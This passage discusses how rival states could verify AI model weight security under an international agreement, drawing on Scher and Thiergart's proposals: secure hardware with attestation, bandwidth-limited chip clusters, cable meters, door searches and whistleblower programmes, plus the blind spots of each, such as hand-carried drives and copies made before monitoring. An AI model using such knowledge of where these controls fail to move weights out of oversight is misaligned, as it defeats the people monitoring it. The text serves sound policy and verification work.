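Checking becomes much harder when the examiner works for a country that would like to have the weights. A rival state might want proof that the weights are secure, even if it would rather be able to take them itself, because it fears that terrorists or a third country will steal them. The two states may also have agreed to limit how they use powerful models, and a copy that leaves a monitored building could be used outside those limits.

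*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on finding AI chips, checking that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and confirming that a tested model is the real one. It treats weight security as a way to support other commitments. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could monitor everything a deployed model does by using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. Thiergart later co-wrote the SL5 standard.

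Ordinary evidence of access controls is hard to share with a rival, because permission tables, key logs and the names of custodians would be very useful to its intelligence service. A penetration test would be too, if the rival's own testers carried it out.

Scher and Thiergart's technical answer is hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. One state could have its model tested inside such hardware, which could also confirm, through attestation, that the weights match those in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they think most of the technical methods they describe need years of development. Even perfect hardware would not solve the completeness problem, because it could show that the machine held the right model but not that this was the only copy.

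They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, if governments let them in. For weights, their most promising idea is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. They describe 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link is fast enough for a model's written answers but far too slow for the corrections that chips exchange when they train together. They propose this to prevent secret training, but the slow link would also hinder copying the weights out, as the SL5 draft's egress limit does.

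A rival state's inspector could check such a limit the same way a tester would check an SL5 enclave's, by putting a meter on each cable. The inspector wouldn't need to see any code or trust the host's staff. The meters wouldn't detect a drive carried out by hand, so the two states would also have to agree on searches at the door. They also wouldn't detect copies of the weights that left before the meters were installed.

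Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have a long history in arms control and can help check nearly any kind of claim. A whistleblower is the only source that might know about the earlier copy. But she would be reporting her own country's breach to a foreign government, or to a body that shares information with one, and most countries would consider that espionage unless the agreement protected her.
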